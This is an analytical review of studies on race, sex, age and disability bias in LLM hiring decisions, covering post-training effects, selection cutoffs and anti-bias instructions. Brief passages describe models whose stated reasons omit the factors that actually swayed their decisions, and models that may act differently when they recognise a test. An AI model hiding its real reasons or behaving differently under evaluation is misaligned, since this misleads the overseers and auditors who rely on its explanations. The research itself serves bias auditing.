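A system that cannot tell good candidates from bad ones may give everyone similar marks, and an auditor who looks only at group averages will call it fair. Kevin Webster calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality" in *Fairness Is Not Enough*. He tested eight AI platforms with resumes that did not suit the job and resumes with manipulated keywords. Several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

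A model can also choose arbitrarily without favouring a group. When GPT-5 compared equally qualified men and women for wind turbine technician jobs, it chose the man in 17% of pairs and the woman in 17%, and abstained in the rest. GPT-4o mini put men at a disadvantage, choosing the man in 33% of pairs and the woman in 49%.

### Do demographic signals override qualifications?

Castleman and colleagues call a candidate "over-assessed" when the model treats that person as better than their qualifications warrant. If two candidates are equally qualified, the model over-assesses one by choosing that person when it should abstain. If one candidate is stronger, the model over-assesses the weaker one by either choosing that person or abstaining.

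| Over-assessed group | Equal pairs, names only | Equal pairs, explicit cues | Unequal pairs, names only | Unequal pairs, explicit cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.39 | Not tested |
| White women | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.42 | Not tested |
| Black men | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.44 | Not tested |
| Black women | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | Not tested |

When candidates were equally qualified and demographic cues were explicit, the models wrongly preferred White men at a rate of 0.14, compared with an average of 0.24 for the other groups. The researchers describe the rates as similar across groups when candidates' qualifications differed. They nevertheless suggest that post-training to reduce bias may have led demographic signals to "override relevant qualifications".

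The experiment does not show whether an explicit demographic cue that sways a choice between equally qualified candidates would still do so against a better-qualified rival. A preference between equals may only break ties. The pairs with unequal qualifications could have settled the question, but in those pairs the researchers signalled race and sex only through names, which had little effect even between equals.

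They do not rule out an override either. White men also had the lowest rate among unequal candidates, at 0.39 against an average of 0.44 for the others, a difference the researchers acknowledge in the appendix. Whether it is more than chance depends on how independent the models' errors were. The 1,159 pairs with candidates from different groups come to about 290 per group if they were evenly spread. A gap of 0.05 would then be about four and a half standard errors if the nine models made their mistakes independently, but only one and a half if they all made mistakes on the same pairs. The researchers report no confidence interval.

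Even a real gap might not mean that the models chose weaker candidates, because the rate combines wrong choices with abstentions, and abstentions made up most of the models' errors elsewhere in the study. The rates also seem too high. By definition they should equal one minus criterion validity, or about 0.16 on average across the nine models, but they range from 0.39 to 0.46. Castleman and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the comparison between groups deserves more trust than the rates themselves.

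Part of the gap between 0.14 and 0.24 could come from the activities used as explicit cues. A Black woman applying for a software job might be listed as "Chair, Black Women in Computer Science Initiative", and a White man as "Chair, European Computer Science Society". In the conference version of the paper, the researchers say that they designed the cues to be equally relevant to the job for every group. But a model might treat the initiative as evidence of mentoring or recruitment work, and it might not interpret "European" as White.

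Castleman and colleagues' forced-choice results don't show whether the preference outweighs better qualifications, because the candidates in each pair were again equally qualified. When the models couldn't abstain, they selected White men least often, although GPT-5 selected all groups at almost the same rate. Chen and Xiao also showed that a large disparity in forced choices can vanish when a model is allowed to declare a tie.

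A direct test would attach explicit demographic cues to candidates of unequal merit, swap the cues between the stronger and the weaker candidate, and count wrong choices separately from abstentions. There is already good evidence of this type for the order of the resumes. Two of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested usually picked the weaker resume when it came second, so order outweighed real qualifications. No one has yet shown the same effect for race or sex.

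### Weighing race and sex against a degree

Another approach is to vary several candidate attributes independently, have a model rate each candidate separately, and compare how much each attribute adds to the score. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, did this with 18 models from 12 developers. The hiring prompt described an applicant for an operations manager job who had eight years of relevant experience and met every essential skill. The applicant's sex, race, age, citizenship and education varied across 32 profiles. Each model rated each profile ten times on a scale from 0 to 100.

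On average, a degree added 2.13 points, being Black rather than White added 1.14, and being a woman rather than a man added 0.37. A White man with a degree would therefore lead a Black woman without one by about

$$2.13 - 1.14 - 0.37 = 0.62 \text{ points}$$

so the degree outweighs both demographic effects together. The margin is uncertain, however. If the three estimates are independent, its standard error is roughly 0.45 points, and a true margin of zero would be compatible with the data. The degree's lead over race alone, 0.99 points, is more secure.

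These are averages over 18 models, and an individual model may weigh race more heavily than a degree. All 18 rated Black applicants above White applicants and degree holders above those without degrees, and 17 rated women above men. When no candidate has a degree, education can't offset these preferences. White men without degrees had the lowest average of the eight combinations of race, sex and education in 13 of the 18 models.

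The degree may also be too weak a qualification for a fair test. The prompt did not list a degree as a requirement, and the applicant already met every essential requirement, so a model could reasonably give it little weight. Ratings averaged 94.68, and one in seven was 100, which left little room for any attribute to add points. The prompt also stated race and sex outright, so names on ordinary resumes might have smaller effects.

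Stronger qualifications seem to matter far more than demographic preference. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancer profiles against each of 16 project descriptions. The largest penalties were for too little experience and for having no history on the platform, while gender and ethnicity had minimal average effects. However, the same evidence of skill or experience could count for more or less depending on the freelancer's demographic group.

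Qualifications also mattered more than demographics in Bone and colleagues' forced-choice audit, where they explained about ten times as much of the variation in callbacks as race, gender and age together. Wang, Shen and Thaler express demographic effects in years of education. All of these figures depend on how much the qualifications in the test vary. Race will look much less important relative to experience if the experiment compares one year of experience with nine than if it compares four years with five.

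### Why a small preference matters more at a strict cutoff

If a preference works like a fixed bonus added to a candidate's score, the size of the bonus determines whether it only breaks ties or also outweighs better qualifications. The bonus can reverse the order of two candidates only if their scores would otherwise differ by less than the bonus.

Suppose a model gives one group a bonus of 0.1 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores. On the ten-point scale in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the bonus would be 0.13 points. Assume also that:

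- without the bonus, both groups' scores follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve;
- every member of the favoured group gets the same bonus;
- the employer applies one cutoff to everybody.

If one candidate is picked at random from each group, the bonus changes which of the two ranks higher in only about 2.8% of pairs.

The effect on pass rates depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. Let $z$ be the cutoff, measured in standard deviations above the other group's average, and let $\Phi$ give the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Then the pass rates are

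$$P_{\text{other}} = 1 - \Phi(z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{favoured}} = 1 - \Phi(z - 0.1)$$

| Other group's pass rate | Favoured group's pass rate | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 points | 0.93 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 points | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 0.77 |

As the employer becomes more selective, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the impact ratio gets worse. The ratio falls below 0.8 once fewer than about 3% of the other group pass the cutoff. The same small bonus would therefore look harmless in an audit where half the applicants pass, but could raise a warning at a company that interviews one applicant in a hundred.

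Even at that company, the candidates who lose their places because of the bonus would have scored at most 0.1 standard deviations higher than those who replace them. The bonus shuts out a noticeable share of one group, but the employer would probably not notice any loss of quality.

A bonus of 0.1 standard deviations is larger than some audits have found. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, Black applicants had an advantage of about 0.036 standard deviations, which was not significant after correction. With a bonus that small, the impact ratio would still be about 0.91 at a cutoff that 1% of applicants pass.

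Real scores can violate the assumptions. Many models give scores in round numbers, so a strict cutoff may fall within a large group of tied candidates. The effect of a name may also vary from one resume to another. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly a million model-written resume summaries. Names changed how the summaries framed candidates, and the resulting instability was concentrated at the extremes of the distribution.

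Effects at the extremes matter because a strict cutoff selects only the highest scorers. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but one group's scores are 5% more spread out. A cutoff that passes 1% of the less spread-out group would pass 1.3% of the more spread-out one, the same as with the bonus of 0.1. An audit that compared only average scores would find no difference between the groups.

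## Did training meant to reduce bias cause the reversal?

Training meant to reduce bias probably did not cause the reversal in most of the models that researchers have been able to check. Post-training often increases a model's preference for women and sometimes its preference for Black candidates. But this increase is overcorrection only if the pre-trained model disadvantaged the group, and few did. Most pre-trained models already favoured women slightly, and the two main studies disagree about race. Neither study separates the effect of training against bias from the effects of the rest of post-training.

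### Correction, overcorrection and amplification in real models

Bone and colleagues tested both the pre-trained and finished versions of each of their ten models. Three of these pairs show the possible outcomes.

| Model | Attribute | Gap before post-training | Gap after post-training | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Race | 7.1 points in favour of White names | 0.2 points in favour of White names | Correction |
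| Granite 4 | Race | 6.5 points in favour of White names | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | Overcorrection |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | Gender | 3.3 points in favour of women | 9.8 points in favour of women | Amplification |

All three gaps moved by about seven points, but an audit of the finished models would have found one neutral model, one nearly neutral model and one with a large bias. Even in Granite 4, most of the change was correction, since the first 6.5 of the 7.5 points closed the gap and only the last point went past zero.

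A change of sign also isn't evidence of what caused it. Training against discrimination is only a small part of post-training, and any other part could change how the model responds to a name.

### Ten matched pairs with race and sex stated outright

Wang, Shen and Thaler ran the larger experiment, which covered 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they used public labour data to generate 100 candidates with plausible education, work experience, grades and skills. They then made eight versions of each resume, one for every combination of sex, race (Black or White) and disability status, and stated all three near the top. A model read the job requirements and two resumes from different candidates, in random order, and had to answer "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 of these choices.

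The two candidates differed in qualifications as well as demographics, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_{\text{sex}}\,s + \beta_{\text{race}}\,r + \beta_{\text{dis}}\,h + \sum_k \delta_k q_k + \lambda o$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model picks candidate A over candidate B, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of that choice. The variable $s$ is 1 if A is a woman and B a man, −1 if A is a man and B a woman, and 0 if they are the same sex. The variables $r$ and $h$ are defined the same way for being Black and for having a disability. Each $q_k$ is the difference between the candidates in one qualification, and $o$ is the difference in their position in the prompt. Each $\beta$ measures how much belonging to a group helps or hurts a candidate when everything else is equal.

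For the 20 post-trained models, the coefficient for women was 0.119. Since $e^{0.119} \approx 1.13$, the models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, so women won about 53% of these contests and men 47%. The models selected Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Being a woman helped about as much as an extra year of education, and being Black about as much as eight extra months. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others favoured non-disabled ones.

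The pre-trained models leaned in the same directions, but only slightly. The table converts the coefficients for the ten matched pairs into the share of contests each group would win against an equally qualified opponent.

| Contest | Pre-trained | Post-trained | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% | Amplification |
| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.4% | Amplification |
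| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | Amplification |

Wang, Shen and Thaler report that post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates by 396% and 413% respectively, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large because the initial effects were small. Post-training would have overcorrected only if the pre-trained models had favoured men and White candidates, and on average they did neither. The result for race is surprising because human employers favour White applicants, and one might expect a model trained on human writing to do the same.

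An average could hide overcorrection in some occupations, such as those where most workers are men. The pre-trained models favoured women more in occupations that employ more women, as a model that had learned stereotypes would. But even in the most male-dominated occupations, the estimated preference for men was close to zero. Post-training raised women's chances by a similar amount regardless of the share of women in an occupation, and by somewhat more in better-paid occupations.

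The matched pairs come from only three developers, Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. The comparison leaves out the OpenAI and Google models because they have no public pre-trained versions. The standard errors in the main regression account for differences between occupations but not between models. They show that the pattern is stable across jobs for these models, but they are weaker evidence of what another developer's post-training would do.

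### A new preference or a better grasp of the task?

Pre-trained models barely responded to qualifications, and a model that picks almost at random can't show much bias. Once post-training teaches it to compare resumes, a faint preference that was already there could become visible.

The regression coefficients measure each attribute's influence relative to the randomness in the model's choices. If post-training only reduced that randomness, every coefficient would grow by the same factor. The table shows the factor by which each coefficient changed, calculated from the estimates that Wang, Shen and Thaler published for the matched pairs.

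| Attribute | Pre-trained coefficient | Post-trained coefficient | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |
| General skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
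| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |

The coefficients on qualifications grew by a factor of about 3.9 on average. Growth by the same factor would account for roughly three quarters of the increase in the advantages of women and Black candidates. The rest could be chance, because the pre-trained coefficients are small and imprecise. By a rough calculation, it is only 1.4 standard errors for women and 1.2 for Black candidates.

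The change in the disability penalty differs more clearly from the common factor, and in an unexpected direction. The penalty grew, but proportionally less than the weight of qualifications. Before post-training, a disability lowered a candidate's chances as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education, compared with 0.9 fewer years afterwards. Disabled candidates still lost more contests after post-training than before, even though disability mattered less relative to qualifications.

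*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similar effect in older models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers. It reports that these models had larger gender bias scores for occupations than comparison models without RLHF, but that the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. When the researchers made the comparison models' output less random, those models' scores were similar to the RLHF models' scores. RLHF appears to have strengthened associations that the models already had.

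The larger gaps can still do harm. A good recruiter would learn to weigh experience more heavily without also weighing sex more heavily. Post-training taught these models to evaluate candidates but not to ignore their demographic groups. It failed to remove a preference, which is different from overcorrecting for bias.

### What Olmo 3's training data contain

Wang, Shen and Thaler also looked for a cause in the training data. Most developers keep these data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models. One dataset contains about 2.15 million example conversations, of which 110,295 concern safety. The researchers used a language model to sort the safety conversations by whether they mentioned a group, discussed how people see or treat it, or argued for its equal standing. Human annotators agreed with at least 98% of the labels they checked.

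Disability came up least often, in about 4.6% of the safety conversations, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was larger among conversations that argued for equality, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race. Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that this helps explain why post-training benefited women and Black candidates but not disabled candidates.

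Three groups are very few for finding a relationship, and they don't all fit. Race had about 10% more conversations in favour of equality than gender did, yet women gained more from post-training than Black candidates. Counting conversations also doesn't show what the model learned from them. An example that teaches a model to refuse a racist joke may not affect how it reads a resume, and the researchers did not retrain Olmo 3 on a different mixture of training data to test this.

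The researchers then examined the models' internal computations. A language model processes text by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers, and the numbers in the last layer determine its answer. The researchers started with two candidates who were both White, male and non-disabled. They changed one of the first candidate's labels and measured how far the numbers in each layer moved towards the answer "1", which would select that candidate. They averaged the results over 1,770 pairs of candidates and compared post-trained with pre-trained models.

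Post-training made almost no difference in the early layers of Olmo-3-32B. By the last layer, it had moved the effect of the female label by 0.267 and the Black label by 0.440 towards selection, and the disability label by 0.083 away from it. Disability also had the least favourable shift in Olmo-3-7B and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B.

This shows where in the computation the model starts to treat the groups differently, but it explains less about why. The last layer almost directly produces the answer, so a difference there is largely the same as the difference in decisions. An internal difference also doesn't always affect a decision. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction in three models' internal numbers that corresponds to expertise. Pushing Gemma-2-2B along this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%,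 and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 24.8%. When only the names on resumes changed, the models' internal expertise signal differed between demographic groups, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly.

### Ten pairs with names only

The resumes in Bone and colleagues' audit signaled demographics only through names and graduation dates. Each of the ten model pairs comes from a different developer, so the results depend less on any one company's methods. The researchers estimated how post-training changed each gap, controlling for how well the candidates matched the vacancy.

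On average, post-training moved the race gap by 1.5 points towards Black candidates and the gender gap by 1.1 points towards women. It moved the age gap by 3.6 points against older candidates. The table gives the gaps for each model, rounded to whole percentage points. A positive number means the group named in the heading was ahead, and a negative number means it was behind.

| Model | Black candidates, before → after | Women, before → after | Older candidates, before → after |
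|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → −2 |
| Falcon H1 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 5 | −4 → −2 |
| Gemma 3 | −7 → 0 | 1 → 4 | −1 → −2 |
| GLM 4 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 0 | −6 → −13 |
| Granite 4 | −6 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 0 → −10 |
| Ministral 3 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | −2 → −6 |
| Moonlight | 0 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 0 → −5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 10 | 0 → −5 |
| Olmo 3 | 2 → 0 | 3 → 2 | −5 → −9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −1 → 1 | 0 → 2 | −3 → −1 |

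The average shift for race is misleading because it comes almost entirely from Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Without them, it is close to zero. Some models moved towards Black candidates and others away from them, but most ended up closer to parity. The average size of the race gap, in either direction, fell from about 2.5 points to 1.1. Moonlight, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the main exception. It had no race gap before post-training and a five-point gap in favour of Black candidates afterwards.

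Only Granite 4 and Qwen 3.5 moved from a significant preference for White names to a significant preference for Black names, and Qwen 3.5's gap was about a point in each direction. Overcorrection was not possible for gender, because no pre-trained model favoured men. The average gender gap grew from about 1.9 to 3.0 points, and Nemotron Nano 3 contributed the most to that growth. Without it, the average shift towards women falls from 1.1 points to 0.5 but remains significant.

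Even in Gemma 3 and Granite 4, post-training may have closed the racial gap by making the models use the rest of the profile, rather than by correcting a racial bias. Before post-training, how well a candidate matched the vacancy had almost no effect on either model's choices. Both models also had to answer with the candidate's name, so they may simply have produced whichever name was more likely as text. Granite 4's gap between White and Black names was about 11 points for women and only 2 points for men, which is hard to explain as a general racial bias. Wilson and Caliskan had already found that name frequency could reverse a racial gap in similarity scores.

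The clearest change was that eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates, and Granite 4 went from no age gap to a ten-point one. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate one applicant at a time, post-training again lowered the ratings of older candidates, by 0.075 points on a ten-point scale. Developers would also want to prevent discrimination against older workers, so training against bias is unlikely to explain this change.

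Post-training also made the models agree with each other more. Bone and colleagues call a candidate systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models pick someone else more than half of the time. The share of candidates who were systemically excluded rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training. Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, but the models' demographic preferences also became somewhat more alike. After post-training, 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones were systemically excluded.

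Intermediate versions of Olmo 3 show when the changes happened. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. At this stage, the gap against older candidates grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points, the two-point advantage of Black candidates disappeared, and women's advantage stayed at 2.6 points. This stage also improved the model most as a recruiter, making it much more responsive to skills. Later training on preferences between answers and on problems with checkable solutions changed the demographic gaps very little.

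### Why the two studies disagree about race

Both studies tested a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model but got opposite results for race. Wang, Shen and Thaler found in their internal measurements that post-training made a Black candidate more likely to be selected, while Bone and colleagues found in their audit that it removed a small advantage Black candidates already had. The two teams used slightly different releases of the finished model, but their different ways of signalling race probably matter more.

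Wang, Shen and Thaler's resumes list race in a block of demographic information, with labels such as "Black or African American". Training conversations about discrimination are likely to use similar words, so what a model learned from them could easily carry over to these resumes. A name such as "Darnell Washington" is a much weaker cue. Explicit labels were also the main cause of the differences found in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. If this explanation is right, the large amplification that Wang, Shen and Thaler found would apply mainly to application forms that state the candidate's race or sex, and much less to ordinary resumes.

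A weakness of the explanation is that Gao and colleagues found preferences for Black-coded names in many finished models without any labels. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did too in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, using an automated search for influences on hiring decisions that seven models did not mention in their reasoning. Every gender or race bias the search flagged favoured women or Black candidates, by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Agreement among so many developers' models suggests a shared cause, but these audits had no pre-trained versions to compare.

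### One experiment in which training did pass zero

The best demonstration of overcorrection comes from a law school scenario rather than hiring. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of Anthropic models saved at different points during RLHF. The researchers gave each version a student's race, sex, test score and grades, and asked whether a law professor should admit the student to an oversubscribed class. They compared the probability of a "yes" for Black and White students who were otherwise identical.

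The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, at first disadvantaged Black students. More RLHF reduced the gap but never closed it, so the bias did not reverse. When the prompt also told the model not to consider race or sex, the gap went from 15 points against Black students after 50 training steps to roughly zero after 600 and 10 points in their favour after 1,000.

Ganguli and colleagues observed the starting bias, the reversal and the gradual effect of training in one model. The reversal appeared only when training was combined with an instruction to be fair, possibly because RLHF made the model respond more strongly to instructions of any kind. The model is also several generations old, and the prompt stated the student's race outright. The study shows that overcorrection can happen, which makes it a reasonable hypothesis for today's hiring models but does not confirm it.

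### Rival explanations

Some of the tilt could come from the text used in pre-training. In both matched-pair studies, the pre-trained models already favoured women on average. Wang, Shen and Thaler measured an advantage of 2.6%, close to the 4% that women have with human employers. Bone and colleagues also cite Itzhak and colleagues (2025), who found that pre-training affects a model's cognitive biases more than later training does.

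Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether training for harmlessness changes racial associations. They trained two pre-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then measured which personality traits and occupations the models associated with tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. These hidden associations hardly changed under any of the training methods. Associations with explicit racial terms changed more easily, which fits the idea that post-training acts mainly on labels. However, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and a dialect in a tweet is a different signal from a name on a resume.

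The models might also be inferring ability from a candidate's group. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges individuals partly by beliefs about their group. It can work in a candidate's favour if an employer thinks that someone who faced more obstacles must be more talented to have reached the same position. Wang, Shen and Thaler found a pattern of this kind in post-trained models, which gave more credit for the same general skills when the candidate was a woman, Black or disabled. When a resume had no work experience, and so no evidence of those skills, women's advantage fell by almost half and the penalty for disabled candidates nearly doubled.

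A fixed bonus for women would not depend on work experience in this way. The pre-trained models also gave extra credit for skills, though much less, so post-training did not create it. The models' conclusions about ability were wrong in this experiment, because the researchers had given every demographic version of a candidate identical qualifications.

Simple occupational stereotypes are a weaker explanation. If models favoured women because they associate women with certain jobs, the preference should be weak or absent in jobs associated with men. But *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit of five models in a Japanese setting, found a preference for women of 0.171 standard deviations for nurses and 0.264 for secretaries, and also 0.207 for finance managers and 0.220 for doctors. This pattern resembles the fairly even increase across occupations that Wang, Shen and Thaler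 found after post-training. Something more general than job stereotypes must be involved, possibly a learned norm about treating women fairly.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The missing experiment would change only the training against bias. Researchers would post-train copies of one pre-trained model on different sets of examples. One copy would get the full set, and another would get the same set without conversations about discrimination. A third would get the full set minus an equal number of safety conversations on other subjects, to show whether the amount of safety training matters more than its subject. Researchers would need to train each version several times, because chance differences between runs could be as large as the gaps being measured.

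The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training against bias | The preference for women and Black candidates shrinks when the conversations about discrimination are missing |
| Learning the task | The preference stays, and at each stage of training it grows in step with the weight of qualifications |
| Pre-training text | The preference stays, and differs between pre-trained models that receive identical post-training |
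| Conclusions about ability | The preference shrinks when resumes contain more direct evidence of skill, whatever the training data |

Several explanations could be partly right, so the size of each change would matter as much as its direction. The test should use both names and explicit labels, since existing studies suggest that post-training affects them differently. To call any change overcorrection, the researchers would also need to start with a model that disadvantages women or Black candidates and understands the task well enough for that disadvantage to be meaningful. A short round of training on resumes without demographic information could provide that baseline.

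Olmo 3 would be a practical choice because its pre-trained model and training data are public. Wang, Shen and Thaler count at most about 17,000 safety conversations that mention gender, race or disability, which is less than 1% of the whole collection. Researchers would still have to search the other conversations and the data used in later training stages, because similar material could remain there.

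## Do anti-bias instructions work, and do the model's reasons show when they fail?

An instruction to ignore race and sex is the easiest safeguard for an employer to add, and early results were promising. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 2 favoured women and non-White people in some hypothetical decisions, and that careful instructions greatly reduced the effect. In later tests with newer models and more realistic prompts, a preference of several percentage points often remained despite such instructions, and in a few models it grew. The reasons models give for their decisions seldom mention race or sex, so reading them is a poor way to check whether an instruction has worked.

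### From short scenarios to realistic prompts

Tamkin and colleagues used scenarios about a paragraph long, each ending in a decision such as whether to hire someone or grant them credit. They varied the person's race and sex, either by stating them or through names and pronouns. In one instruction, they told the model it was "really really important" that demographic characteristics not influence the decision, and warned of legal consequences for discriminating either against historically disadvantaged groups or in their favour.

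Real screening prompts contain much more than these scenarios did. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instructions still work when the prompt describes a particular employer. They took the resumes of information technology workers, gave each one Black and White male and female names, and asked seven models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The simple version of the prompt left out details of the employer, while the realistic version named Meta, listed three office locations and quoted the company's careers page.

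The table shows callback gaps in percentage points when models answered only "yes" or "no", averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean higher callback rates for Black candidates in the race columns and for women in the gender columns.

| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, Meta prompt | Gender, simple prompt | Gender, Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
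| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

With the simple prompt, most gaps were close to zero, although GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points. With the Meta prompt, all seven models favoured Black candidates and women, and the race gap reached almost 12 points. Some of these gaps are also large by the legal measure, the impact ratio. Under one instruction, Mistral Small 24B accepted 44.1% of Black candidates and 29.7% of White ones, a ratio of 0.67.

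The wording of the instruction made little difference on average. The next table averages the gaps for the Meta prompt over the seven models.

| Instruction | Lead of Black candidates | Lead of women |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination is illegal | 7.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Do not discriminate for or against any group (from Tamkin and colleagues) | 6.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements | 7.0 points | 3.9 points |
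| A long statement of fairness principles | 8.4 points | 2.5 points |

Black candidates still led by 6.4 and 8.4 points under the second and fourth instructions, which explicitly rule out helping disadvantaged groups. It therefore seems unlikely that these leads arose because a model misread a general warning about discrimination as a request for such help. Each gap for an individual model is based on only about 110 to 120 resumes, so the differences between instructions could easily be due to chance.

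Karvonen and Marks's experiment shows that large gaps can remain despite an anti-bias instruction. It doesn't show how much the instruction helped, because they published no results from prompts without one. Without the instruction, the gaps might still have been small in the simple version, and they might have been even larger with the Meta prompt.

### Why did company details produce a gap?

Meta's careers page praises varied backgrounds and calls for different voices, which could lead a model to favour minority candidates. To test this, Karvonen and Marks deleted the text about diversity and reran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preference for Black and female candidates remained about as large, which counts against this explanation.

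It doesn't rule out a subtler version, because the prompt still named Meta, and a model may associate the company with diversity programmes. The researchers also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir, but both texts praise diverse views or backgrounds, so those results are weaker evidence about the role of diversity language.

The Meta prompt also made the models stricter, and a stricter standard can reveal a preference that was there all along. Mistral Small 24B accepted about 86% of White candidates with the simple prompt but only 34% with the Meta prompt. If its preference works like a fixed bonus added to a bell curve of scores, the 1.9-point gap in the simple version corresponds to a bonus of about 0.09 standard deviations. At the stricter standard, the same bonus would produce a gap of

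$$\bigl[1-\Phi(0.41-0.09)\bigr]-\bigl[1-\Phi(0.41)\bigr]\approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so the company details seem to have strengthened the preference itself.

Karvonen and Marks also varied the strictness directly. They first asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, which reduced the race gaps with the Meta prompt to 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost 4 for GPT-4o. They then added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, and the gaps rose to 7.4, 7.8 and 4.6 points. (They used the older Claude model here because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under this rule.)

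GPT-4o became so strict that small gaps in percentage points were large relative differences. Under the instruction about hidden assumptions, it accepted 28 of 222 applications with Black names and 14 of 222 with White names. The gap is 6.3 points, but the impact ratio is 0.5 because it accepted applications with White names half as often.

Another possibility is that the simple prompt looks more like a discrimination test. Lukk found that models divided charitable aid less equally when the requests differed in more than the claimants' names. Longer company text could have a similar effect, but Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the models recognised either version as a test.

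### Tests of instructions in 2026

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the audit of five models with Japanese resumes, compared prompts with and without an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and sex completely and not to infer sex from the name. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on a ten-point scale without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it.

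That reduction was not statistically significant. In the main analysis, the instruction reduced the preference by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. Even the largest reduction in that range would leave more than half of the original preference. Llama 3.3 70B had no significant preference without the instruction but had a significant preference for women with it. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different one might work better.

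Instructions have done better in some other tasks. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to requests for salary estimates. This reduced demographic differences in most models but increased them in others, including GLM 5.1. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) found that instructions to avoid bias made recommendations fairer overall but sometimes tilted them too far towards one group, for example by suggesting news about women's empowerment.

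Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a more ambiguous instruction, which asked for fair evaluation and cited the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion". The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis and covers older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Without the instruction, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most recommended higher pay for men. The instruction did not consistently reduce either difference.

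Their measure makes it hard to say how much difference the instruction made. It equals one minus the p-value of a test for a gender difference, averaged over the pairs of genders. A p-value depends on the number of answers and their variability as well as the size of the difference. With thousands of answers, a trivial gap and a serious one can both score close to 1, and the score can fall because the answers became noisier.

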